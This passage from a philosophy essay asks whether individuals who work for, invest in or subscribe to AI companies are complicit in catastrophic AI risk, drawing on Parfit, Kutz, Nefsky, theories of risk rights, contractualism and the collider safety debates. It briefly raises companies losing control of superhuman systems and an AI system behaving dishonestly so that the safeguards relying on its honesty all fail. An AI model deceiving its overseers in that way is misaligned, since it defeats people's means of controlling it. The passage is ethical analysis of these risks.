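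Another of Parfit's cases separates these two explanations. One morning only one torturer comes to work. His victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. He presses his button, with the same effect as one press among a thousand, but this time he belongs to no group. If he acts wrongly, the effect of his press explains why, without any appeal to a group. Parfit was inclined to think that the torturer does act wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he preferred to appeal to the group as the less controversial explanation.

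Anyone persuaded by Barnett or Hedden should accept the view Parfit himself was inclined to take. If another five hundred turns would make the pain much worse, some of those turns must make it worse, and the lone torturer has no evidence that his turn isn't one of them. The appeal to groups is therefore most useful when one person's act really has no effect, as when each of two gunmen knows that the other will not miss.

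### Acts that together harm people

Parfit argues that in such cases an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. By this principle, both gunmen acted wrongly. But the principle needs a rule for deciding whose acts are in the set, because the victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit's rule is that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, which excludes Astaire.

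The rule has some attractive results. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves somebody else's life in the only way he can, which also kills the dying man at once and painlessly. The man would have lived if X had acted differently, so the smallest group is X alone, and Y is not in it even though he did the killing.

The rule is harder to apply to larger groups. If five people stand on a platform and the weight of four is enough to lift some trapped miners to safety, any two of the five could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so there are ten smallest groups instead of one. An obvious fix is to include everyone who belongs to any of these groups, much as Porter and colleagues count all three people pushing the stalled car as causes.

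Even the repaired rule fails for the torturers if a single press never matters. Take any group of torturers whose absence would have spared the victims. If one press makes no difference, the absence of all but one of its members would also have spared them. So there is no smallest such group, and the rule applies to nobody. Nefsky notes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit conceded in 1986 that his rules exclude the acts he meant them to capture.

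Parfit also offered a principle for the torturers that depends on what each of them knows and believes. A torturer acts wrongly if he knows that people will suffer if enough of the group act as he does, knows that they will suffer most if everyone does, and believes that enough of the others will act. The principle does not require a common purpose, so it makes a torturer who works only for the pay as guilty as a sadist. But if one press never matters, it is false that people suffer most when everyone acts, and Parfit admitted that the principle needed a complicated qualification.

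By 1988 Parfit had given up the appeal to groups altogether. "I now believe that the mistake was mine," he wrote in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988). He argued that individuals make decisions, and that other people's acts are part of the circumstances in which a person decides. She should do whatever has the best expected result on her evidence. Suppose ten miners are together in one of two flooding shafts, and are equally likely to be in either. She can close a gate that saves all ten if they are in one shaft but none if they are in the other, or close a gate that saves nine wherever they are. She should save the nine. A gunman who reasons this way should not shoot, because the other gunman might miss.

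Expected harm explains why most real gunmen act wrongly by firing, since they can't be certain of each other's aim. But it cannot explain why firing still seems wrong when a gunman is certain that the other will kill the victim.

### Taking part in a joint project

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz tries to explain such wrongdoing in *Complicity* (2000). According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine's report of a talk Kutz gave about the book, people normally assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. On those assumptions, whole groups can do terrible things for which no member is accountable. Kutz's examples include a firing squad whose members all take comfort from knowing that one of them has a blank cartridge.

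Kutz bases accountability on intention instead. As Nefsky explains his view, a person takes part in a collective action if she intends to do her part in it and her idea of the project overlaps enough with the others'. Someone who fills a bucket with water to wet the sand for a group's sandcastle is helping to build it, but she would not be if she filled the bucket to empty it over a friend's head. Kutz calls each participant an inclusive author of the group's action. She can truly say "we did it", and she is accountable for the consequences, including those nobody intended.

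The project can therefore be innocent. Kutz imagines two friends having a picnic. While one fetches drinks from the car, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The friend at the car did nothing wrong, but the picnic was hers too, so Kutz thinks she may owe the gardener an apology or some help with the damage. An AI engineer can likewise be accountable for a disaster that everyone at her company was trying to avoid.

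However, the picnic also shows that being accountable is different from having acted wrongly. To condemn the torturers, Kutz needs a further premise, such as that people should not join a project they expect to do harm. Nefsky doubts that this is enough. She asks why authorship should make joining wrong if joining changes nothing for the victims. A torturer might want to avoid owing anyone an apology, but that reason is about the torturer's own position and has little to do with the victims' pain.

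Nefsky also questions whether the torturers are taking part in the torture. Kutz defines a person's part as what she ought to do if the group is to achieve its goal. A torturer who knows that pressing her button makes no difference, and does it only because someone pays her fifty dollars, may not see it as her part in anything. Kutz could instead count merely expressing support for the project as doing one's part, but then an altruist could do his part for the thirsty men by holding up a sympathetic banner and keeping his water.

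This objection is weaker against people with assigned roles. Kutz allows that a person's intention can be implicit in what she does. A torturer who arrives for her shift, presses the button when the supervisor signals and reports any fault in the machine is fitting her conduct to the project, whatever she believes about her own effect. Nefsky replies that these details are not part of the original case. She is right, but such details are normal in a company.

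A more serious limitation, which Kutz acknowledges, is that many collective harms involve no joint project. Drivers, for example, do not set out to do their part in warming the planet. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson 2013) argues for expanding Kutz's principle to blame contributors for collective wrongs such as genocide, even when they are not individually guilty of the whole wrong. Nefsky suggests a different extension, in which drivers could jointly set out to limit the damage, and the value of that project might give them a reason to join.

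### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own account, from *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), holds that an act can help bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference to it. The account does not require a joint project. In a 2016 post for the series *Featured Philosop-her*, she points out that many people vote because they think their vote helps elect their candidate, even though they don't expect it to decide the result.

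Not every causal contribution helps. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo sets out a definition of helping that she later criticises. An act that could be part of the cause of an outcome can help to bring it about if and only if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people did acts of that kind. Suppose a driver has paid a parking meter until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. Adding more coins does not help her avoid a fine. The extra time may be what a passing police officer sees, but she was already in no danger of being fined for paying too little.

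By contrast, an altruist's pint can help, because a lack of pints might leave the men thirsty. A torturer can help by not pressing the button, because the victims' pain might continue if too few people refrain. This reasoning doesn't depend on who belongs to the group or what the torturers intend.

For a contribution to help, the outcome must still be open. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) imagines that Bill Gates has built a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the cart to the top whatever the altruists do, so adding a pint does nothing to relieve thirst. Similarly, if investors would replace any amount of lost revenue, a subscriber could not help to slow the company by cancelling. But if they would make up for a few cancellations and not for ten million, the company's spending would still depend on how many subscribers cancel.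 On Nefsky's account, a subscriber could then help by cancelling, even if her own cancellation made no difference, as long as it was still possible both that enough people would cancel to slow the company and that too few would.

Fanciullo thinks this makes it too easy to help. He replaces the other altruists with one mechanism that will release either 9,999 pints or none, with the same chance of success as before. Adding one more pint now seems pointless, but the men might still stay thirsty for lack of water, so Nefsky's conditions appear to hold. She could reply that a pint can help only if the men might stay thirsty because of too few *acts*, and a mechanism doesn't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 mechanisms, each as likely to release its pint as the altruist it replaces. It would be strange if a pint could help when people hold the other pints but not when machines do. In his last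 version, everyone else on earth will die unless enough water arrives, and this reply would still imply that there is no reason to add a pint.

The number of possible totals better explains these cases. With one mechanism, the cart will receive almost everything or almost nothing from elsewhere, and one more pint is unlikely to matter in either case. With thousands of independent altruists or machines, the total could fall at many points in between. Hedden's argument about uncertainty then gives a reason to contribute, whether people or machines supply the rest. Fanciullo's cases therefore suggest that much of the appeal of helping comes from the chance of making a difference, which Nefsky wanted to avoid relying on.

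### When the harm may never happen

Parfit wrote his principles for groups that do harm. If AI development ends well, nobody will have belonged to a group that caused a catastrophe. But suppose the torturers' thousand presses together created only a 10% chance of switching on the machines, and today the machines stayed off. It is hard to believe that this luck would clear the torturers of wrongdoing. The natural fix is to say that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together impose an unjustified risk. However, the torturers' case doesn't help us decide which risks are justified, because nothing can be said in favor of their project, whereas AI developers can point to medical research and other benefits.

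Kutz's account needs a similar change, since nobody can owe an apology or compensation for a catastrophe that has not occurred. But an employee may still be an author of the gamble while its result is unknown. Nefsky's account fits risk most easily, because on her definition a person can help only while the outcome is undecided.

The accounts also support duties of very different strength. For Parfit in 1984, each torturer does a grave wrong every time he presses the button. On Kutz's view, a participant may owe no more than an apology. Nefsky argues for what she calls, borrowing from Kant, an imperfect obligation. A person must refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but has no duty, even a pro tanto one, to refrain on every occasion. Nefsky therefore agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that one Sunday drive is not wrong. An imperfect obligation suits monthly subscriptions better than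 careers, because a customer can stop and start again, but someone who works full time for five years in the same laboratory can hardly claim that she refrains on other occasions.

### Does complicity spread too far?

One objection is that if small contributions make people complicit, everyone is complicit in everything and the accusation loses its meaning. A person in a rich country contributes slightly to an enormous number of harms. For example, many people who bought graphics cards for computer games helped finance the chip industry that AI depends on, and many who wrote on public websites supplied text for training language models.

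This is a serious problem for the simplest participation view, which the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren proposed in 2020. They hold that anyone who adds to the quantity that causes a harm, such as greenhouse gas in the air, joins the group that causes the harm, whatever she intends. Nefsky replies with a case in which a villain opens the locks on a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A bystander dives in to rescue him, and her body raises the water by an imperceptible and harmless amount. On the simple view, she has joined the group that is drowning him, and this gives her a reason not to dive in, even if other reasons outweigh it.

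The simple view also requires too little of people who could do some good. If participating only requires adding water to the cart, an altruist can participate by giving a single drop and keeping the rest of his pint, but if everyone did that, the men would stay thirsty.

Kutz can avoid the problem by appealing to intention. The rescuer does not intend to do her part in a drowning, and the person who bought a graphics card for games did not intend to do his part in building AI. But this also leaves out ordinary drivers, although together they do great damage. Nefsky's account includes the drivers but leaves out the rescuer, because her effect on the water level could not contribute to the drowning.

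Parfit accepted that responsibility spreads widely. He argued that when most people lived in small communities, they could reasonably assume they had harmed nobody if nobody had grounds for complaint. Today each person can slightly affect thousands or millions of others, so it is no surprise if many ordinary acts are open to moral criticism. This is a good reply if the claim is only that people have many weak reasons to act differently, but it is much less convincing if each contribution is supposed to be gravely wrong, because nobody could avoid all of them.

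### Who shares a joint project in AI?

The researchers and engineers who build an AI company's models are the clearest participants in Kutz's sense. They have assigned roles, coordinate their work and know roughly what they are building together. None of them has to want a catastrophe, or believe that the company would fail without her, to count as a participant. Executives also qualify, as do investors who back a company because they want it to build more powerful systems. Someone who owns a small share of the company through a pension fund probably doesn't, because she may not know that she owns it.

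Most subscribers do not take part in the project. A customer who pays for help with her emails intends to get her emails written, and the company's research budget grows as a side effect. A subscriber who pays because she wants this company to reach superhuman AI before its rivals does take part, because she intends to contribute to the company's goal, even though her subscription has the same effect on the risk.

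Firms that build products on an AI company's models are harder to classify. If a firm buys access on standard terms, its staff share a project with each other, and the AI company is only a supplier. If the two companies design a product together, or the firm tests unreleased models to help improve them, the firm's staff begin to share in the AI company's project too.

Competing AI companies do not share a project, even if their competition produces much of the danger. An engineer at one company does not take part in building its rivals' systems. But she shares responsibility for the consequences of her own company's work, including when its progress leads rivals to take less care.

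## An ordinary car journey: when a small risk may be imposed on others

An engineer does nothing wrong by taking part in an AI company's project if it is permissible for the company to impose the risks that the project creates. The company could defend those risks by comparing them with driving, which almost everyone approves of even though it endangers strangers. Slightly more than one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, and many of the dead are the drivers themselves or their passengers. A ten-mile trip therefore has something like a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone outside the car. Hardly anyone thinks the driver needs a better reason for the trip than going out for ice cream.

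Expected value gives a simple explanation. If the victim would have lived another 40 years, the trip costs other people about two minutes of life in expectation, and the ice cream may be worth that. But this method adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that it lets one person's profit justify another's danger. A polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole even though its neighbours bear all the health risk and get little of the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of choosing between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Maximising expected value requires the first option, since 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than one. Many people would choose the second because it is fairer, and to justify that choice they need a theory that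 takes into account who bears a risk.

### A right against risk

It is hard to say what a right not to be harmed implies about risk. In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of violating someone's right could be and still violate that right when imposed on them.

Suppose first that people have a right only against actual harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. If only harm infringes a right, the gunman has infringed none, although a bystander would have been justified in using force to stop him. By the same reasoning, an AI company that recklessly risked everyone's lives would have wronged nobody if no harm resulted.

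If people instead have a right against every risk of harm, then almost every act infringes somebody's rights. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Making toast, for example, has a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, so such a right would forbid it. The right would also let any resident of a town stop everyone else from driving.

Nozick was unconvinced by the obvious compromise, a right only against risks above some threshold, because people who believe in property rights think that stealing even a pin violates them. If a harm of any size can violate a right, it is unclear why a risk must reach a minimum probability to do so.

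Smith discusses two cases that make trouble for any threshold. In one, the gunman picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet. With six chambers in each, the chance of a death is 1 in 600,000, which falls below a threshold of, say, 1 in 500,000. Yet he still may not do it for fun. In the other, which comes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, he exposes one neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, he exposes each of a million people downstream to a 1 in a million chance. A threshold between these two figures protects the neighbour but nobody on the river. However, if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

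1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The hypothetical chatbot subscriber from the first section is in a similar position to the man at the river. She adds 1 in 100 billion to each person's chance of dying. A driver who passes a thousand people on a ten-mile trip adds about ten times as much to the risk each of them faces. A threshold for the risk to each individual permits both actions, even though the driver's expected harm is a ten-millionth of a death and the subscriber's is 0.08 deaths, nearly a million times more.

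McCarthy gives up the threshold. He holds that imposing any risk on others infringes a right, but that a person may do so if her reasons are strong enough. On this view, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights instead of one. Smith objects that people make toast for trivial reasons, and that a right that such reasons can override counts for very little.

Smith's own solution is to measure risk by normalcy as well as by probability. A death from Russian roulette needs no special explanation, however many revolvers there are, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. A death from making toast does need one, such as faulty wiring and a cook who had fallen asleep. Smith proposes that people have a right not to be exposed by others to harm that could occur without anything abnormal happening. Careful driving probably doesn't violate this right, since a fatal crash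 usually has an explanation like a burst tyre or a driver who was looking at her phone.

Whether AI development passes this test depends on how a catastrophe would come about, and researchers disagree about that. Some expect a company that builds superhuman systems with present methods to lose control of them unless something unusual prevents it. If they are right, a catastrophe would need no special explanation. Others think a catastrophe would take a chain of strange failures. Someone could hold either view and put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, so forecasts alone can't settle which view is right.

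### Fair exchange of risks

Hansson keeps a right against all risk, but treats it as prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something overrides it. The task is then to say what overrides it. He considers five rules, each of which allows one person to expose another to a risk only under some condition:

1. Someone gains more than the risk costs. This would allow the Swedish factory to endanger its neighbours for other people's profit.
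2. The person at risk gains more than the risk costs her. This would forbid nearly all traffic, since she gains nothing from most strangers' journeys.
3. She gains in this way, or several people face the same risk and she gains from the arrangement as a whole. This allows driving, because each person accepts danger from other drivers in exchange for being free to drive. But it only allows people to exchange risks of the same kind.
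4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A person can now accept pollution from a factory whose products she never buys, if people elsewhere accept pollution from a factory whose products she uses.
5. The system is also equitable.

He adds the last condition to rule out a system with two classes of worker. The upper class lives in safety, while the lower class does the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The system benefits everyone, but the lower class does not get a fair share of the benefits.

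This is a good account of why people accept traffic. It also requires a company to justify the risk to each person rather than point to a favourable total. But Hansson calls it a preliminary proposal, and Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, complains that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights has mostly not gone beyond sketches. One gap is that the proposal doesn't settle how much the system includes. If it includes all of modern technology, nearly everyone gains from it, and almost any single risk can be justified by those gains. If it includes only AI, the company has to show much more. It is also unclear what the system should be compared with. A pedestrian who never drives benefits from ambulances and deliveries, but she might benefit more from a town with fewer cars.

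Hansson insists that the right is overridden but does not disappear, so those who impose a risk may still have duties afterwards. Drivers, for example, carry insurance to compensate the people they injure. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, observes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of the case for risky but useful activities. Compensation would be impossible after an extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

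### Contractualism before and after the event

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, also requires a justification to each person. An act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for reasons of her own. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time without adding them together, so they would save one person from death rather than any number of people from mild headaches. When an act is risky, they must decide whether to judge it by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by the complaints of those who turn out to be harmed (*ex post*).

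*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the first approach. Its main example, as described in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), is a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently of the others, a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand children will die if they all receive it. After the event, a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the *ex post* approach selects Vaccine 1.

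Beforehand, things look different. Rüger gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The expected value for each child is then

Vaccine 1: 8  
Vaccine 2: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

Someone who cared only about one child, whichever child that was, would choose Vaccine 2 for her. Frick concludes that one can justify choosing Vaccine 2 to every child.

Driving supports his approach. In any year drivers will almost certainly kill somebody, and the victim's complaint is stronger than any one driver's interest in getting to work by car. Driving therefore seems wrong when judged afterwards (*ex post*), even though the benefit to each person of living in a society with cars can outweigh the risk to her when judged beforehand. *The Luckless and the Doomed* maintains that the *ex post* approach is still defensible, and considers how its defenders could avoid prohibiting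 valuable activities like driving.

Rüger's objection to Frick uses a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. The villain offers a choice between having him shoot at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, and having him shoot at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the hostages, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists must save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Each then has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the *ex ante* approach now requires choosing the ordinary box, which kills Zeta. Rüger cannot see why it should matter that nobody knows who is in the box.

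*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount complaints for objective chance but not for ignorance. This view seems to save Zeta, because it is already settled who is in the ordinary box. The view would be hard to apply to AI, because nobody knows how much of the outcome is already settled by facts about the technology.

Contractualists judge principles rather than isolated acts, so they can consider millions of tiny contributions together by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that lets all 100 million people subscribe. In the hypothetical example, the subscriptions together add 0.1 percentage points to each person's chance of death, the same risk as Vaccine 2. For someone with 40 years left to live, this is an expected loss of about two weeks. Judged beforehand, the principle is acceptable if what the subscriptions pay for is worth more than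 that to each person, including people who never use a chatbot. Better medicines could plausibly be worth two weeks of life. If AI development as a whole adds ten percentage points, the expected loss is four years, and it is much harder to believe that everyone will gain that much.

This reasoning leaves out part of what is bad about extinction, because the strongest complaint is one person's loss of her life, and it becomes no stronger if everyone else dies too. The *ex post* approach has a different difficulty with AI. It forbids Vaccine 2 because some child will almost certainly die, but AI development may well harm nobody in this way. Its defenders need to say how much weight to give a complaint that probably no one will ever have.

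### Absolute prohibitions

Some moral theories forbid killing an innocent person whatever the consequences. If the prohibition covers any chance of killing, it forbids driving. If it covers only certain killing, it forbids almost nothing, because even a gun at someone's head may misfire. A threshold seems unavoidable, but Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that thresholds lead to contradictory verdicts. (This Smith is Michael, not Martin.)

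In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody knows for sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose the threshold allows the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. Now suppose that two skiers threaten two different groups, and that each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

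1 − 0.96² = 7.84%,

which is above the threshold, so shooting both is forbidden. Yet shooting both consists of nothing more than shooting one and shooting the other. With twenty skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 56%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that prohibitions of this kind protect individual people, and that a pair of skiers is not an additional person with rights. Each skier can object only to the chance that he himself is innocent, which is 4% no matter how many other skiers there are. Both shots are therefore permissible, and the contradiction disappears. But if the threshold for endangering bystanders works the same way, the man may also dump his chemical in the river, since nobody downstream faces more than a 1 in a million risk.

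One could instead apply the threshold to everything a person does over her life. On the figures above, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 0.6% chance of killing somebody outside her car. If the limit were 0.5%, she would have to stop driving after about 42 years, however safe her next trip was. A third option is to let the prohibition weaken gradually as the probability falls. This avoids both problems, but a large enough benefit could then outweigh the prohibition, so it would no longer be absolute.

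Aboodi and colleagues reject adding up risks to different people. Their reply is a weaker defence of AI companies than of the polluter, because the effects of 100 million subscriptions all fall on the same people, and each person can add up the risks to herself. It is unclear whether she can hold any one subscriber responsible for that total risk, or only for the 1 in 100 billion that the subscriber adds.

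### Comparing AI with driving

Driving is acceptable mostly because of four features. The people it endangers also benefit from it, a reasonably fair procedure governs it, drivers take precautions, and even the worst crash kills a limited number of people. An activity might be permissible without having all four, but a company that compares itself to a careful driver should be able to show that its own activity has them.

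Whether AI development meets the condition of **mutual benefit** is open to dispute. A medicine developed with AI could help people who have never used a chatbot, and developers share the danger they create, unlike a factory owner who lives far from the smoke. But more than two billion people do not use the internet. They face the same chance of extinction as the companies' shareholders and so far have much less to gain. Reciprocity is also limited, because a pedestrian can learn to drive, but most people cannot start an AI company. Distributing the benefits widely could change this, but nobody has guaranteed that it will happen.

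The condition of **consent or fair procedure** is not met at the global level. Demanding everyone's actual consent would be unreasonable because, as Hansson points out, people could then veto each other's cars and coal fires, and society would come to a standstill. Drivers instead follow laws that elected legislatures can change. AI companies have to obey laws too, but a legislature represents only one country, and no body that represents the whole world has approved any level of catastrophic risk.

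Asking what everyone *would* agree to does not fill the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls and John Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected well-being. Rawls's choosers would probably reject a gamble on extinction that Harsanyi's would accept if the benefits were large enough.

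**Reasonable precautions** are at best partly in place. AI companies take some, such as testing their models before release. But the experts in the Delphi study thought that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by almost half. If they are even roughly right, companies and governments are not taking some reasonable precautions.

It is also harder to know which precautions work for AI than for cars. Engineers tested air bags with dummies of many sizes before the bags became standard, but they still injured people. The engineers then studied real accidents and made such injuries much less common and severe. AI companies can learn from small failures in the same way, but not from an extinction. Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to if they share a weakness. If three safety valves each fail once in a thousand times, the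 chance of all three failing together is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. Likewise, several safeguards that depend on an AI system behaving honestly could all fail if it behaves dishonestly.

AI development fails the condition of **a limit on the worst outcome** if catastrophe is possible at all. Hansson explains why this matters even to people who normally maximise expected value. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. This reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear war, because there would not be many such wars for chance to even out over. The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli argues that it is prima facie immoral to impose certain risks on future generations, especially risks to the resources they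 will need to live.

However, a strict limit would forbid any act with the slightest chance of ending humanity, and the particle collider case raises the question of whether such chances should count. It could also forbid accepting a small risk to escape a larger one, for instance if AI helped to prevent a pandemic. More plausibly, the justification must become stronger as the worst outcome becomes worse. The acceptability of driving then does little to justify the risk a company imposes, since it shows only that people may impose small risks of limited harm.

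### From the company to the individual

A company can breach these conditions without every contributor doing so. Suppose a taxi company neglects its cars' brakes. A mechanic who knowingly approves faulty brakes fails to take reasonable precautions, and so does a driver who knows about the fault and takes the car out. A passenger does not fail in this way, even though her fare helps keep the company in business. Each person's duty to take precautions depends on what they know and control.

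Mutual benefit and fair procedure are different because no individual can provide them alone. In a country without traffic laws, the lack of a legislature's approval does not by itself make it wrong for a careful driver to drive. But she cannot justify the risk she imposes by saying that a fair system allows it, so she needs another justification.

A person who contributes to AI likewise has no risk to justify if she adds nothing to the risk and takes no part in the company's project, and the company's breach is not hers. If she does add to the risk or take part, comparing AI to driving is not enough to justify what she does. She needs a justification that fits her own act, such as the good it does. An engineer who releases a model after her company has skipped a test she knows the model needs is like the taxi driver with faulty brakes. Most subscribers are more like the passenger, although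 a subscriber who has read the companies' own warnings knows that the brakes may be faulty.

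## A particle collider: tiny and uncertain probabilities of total catastrophe

The chatbot subscriber can still say that a chance of one in 100 billion is too small to count. Physicists have had to decide when a chance of ending the world is small enough to ignore. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), built to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Newspapers asked whether the collisions could destroy the Earth. The same worry returned in 2008, when CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was finishing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

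### The cosmic-ray argument

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways a collision might end the world. It might create a black hole that swallows the matter around it. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert every nucleus it touched into more "strange matter" until the whole Earth was converted. They focused mostly on the strangelet. It would be dangerous only if strange matter is stable, if very small lumps of it last long enough, if those lumps have a negative charge and so attract nuclei, and if the collider can make one. They thought all four conditions unlikely.

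They also had evidence that did not depend so heavily on theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei like the ones that RHIC would use. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and over its lifetime about 10²⁸ energetic iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on its surface without turning it into strange matter. For the second scenario the evidence is stronger still. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now, and RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. That limits the chance of disaster to about

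2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the argument from the Moon. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything produced flies off at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it next hit something. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. They therefore looked at collisions in space between cosmic rays, a few of which are nearly head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in the gas that forms stars, and a star containing one would eventually explode much like a supernova. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, they calculated that the chance of RHIC making a dangerous strangelet must be below 2 in a billion per year, or 1 in 50 million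 over its planned ten years.

Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this bound has a gap too, because it fails if strangelets decay after about a ten-millionth of a second. That is too soon for them to reach a star but perhaps long enough for them to do damage in a laboratory. Any bound of this kind fails under odd enough assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues preferred to rely on the theoretical reasons for thinking that RHIC could not make a dangerous strangelet.

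Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, applied the cosmic-ray argument to CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth so often that they have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times. The difference in speed matters again, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth. But an electrically charged one would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and even a neutral one would have stopped inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. The Earth, the Sun and stars of both these kinds still exist. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". CERN's management had commissioned the review, and four of its five authors worked at CERN.

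### A small chance of six billion deaths

A 1 in 50 million chance sounds negligible. It is about the chance that an American will die in a shark attack this year. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that this comparison leaves out how many people would die. The world then had about 6 billion people, so the bound that Dar and colleagues had published allowed for as many as

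1/50,000,000 × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths.

Jaffe and colleagues had calculated several bounds from the survival of the Moon, and the most cautious was about 1 in 100,000 over ten years. That allows for

1/100,000 × 6 billion = 60,000 expected deaths.

The probability of catastrophe must be below 1 in 6 billion for the expected number of deaths to be below one, and Kent thought it should be much lower than that before anyone calls it negligible.

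The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit on the expected toll. The true risk could be anywhere below the bound, and if current physics is right, it is exactly zero. Kent objected that physicists had presented the bounds as reassuring on their own. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a remark they withdrew after Kent criticised it. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were at their bound of 2 in a billion per year, the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

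Physicists had set a limit of this kind before, with no better justification. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent could not see how the three-in-a-million limit had been calculated, and the physicist Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made it up.

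Kent looked for a better limit in ordinary safety policy. British guidelines on radioactive waste aimed to keep the chance of an accident that would typically kill about five people below one in a million per year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from an accident that kills everyone would limit its chance to about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. If humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years with a population of 10 billion, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit by another factor of ten million.

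One reply is that these limits ignore the benefits of physics. Kent accepted that benefits can justify a risk, but he doubted that any government would have let RHIC run if it were certain to kill 120 people. If he was right, the benefits do not justify 120 expected deaths either, at least for someone who thinks risking lives is no more acceptable than taking them. Some people involved in the decision suggested instead that a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, which may have about a one in a billion chance of ending humanity each year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

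Kent's arithmetic is hard to fault, but its relevance to RHIC is less clear, because the case for the collider's safety did not have to depend on the bounds. Jaffe and colleagues thought the theoretical arguments were enough, and Kent did not try to estimate how low a probability those arguments support.

### When the safety argument is wrong

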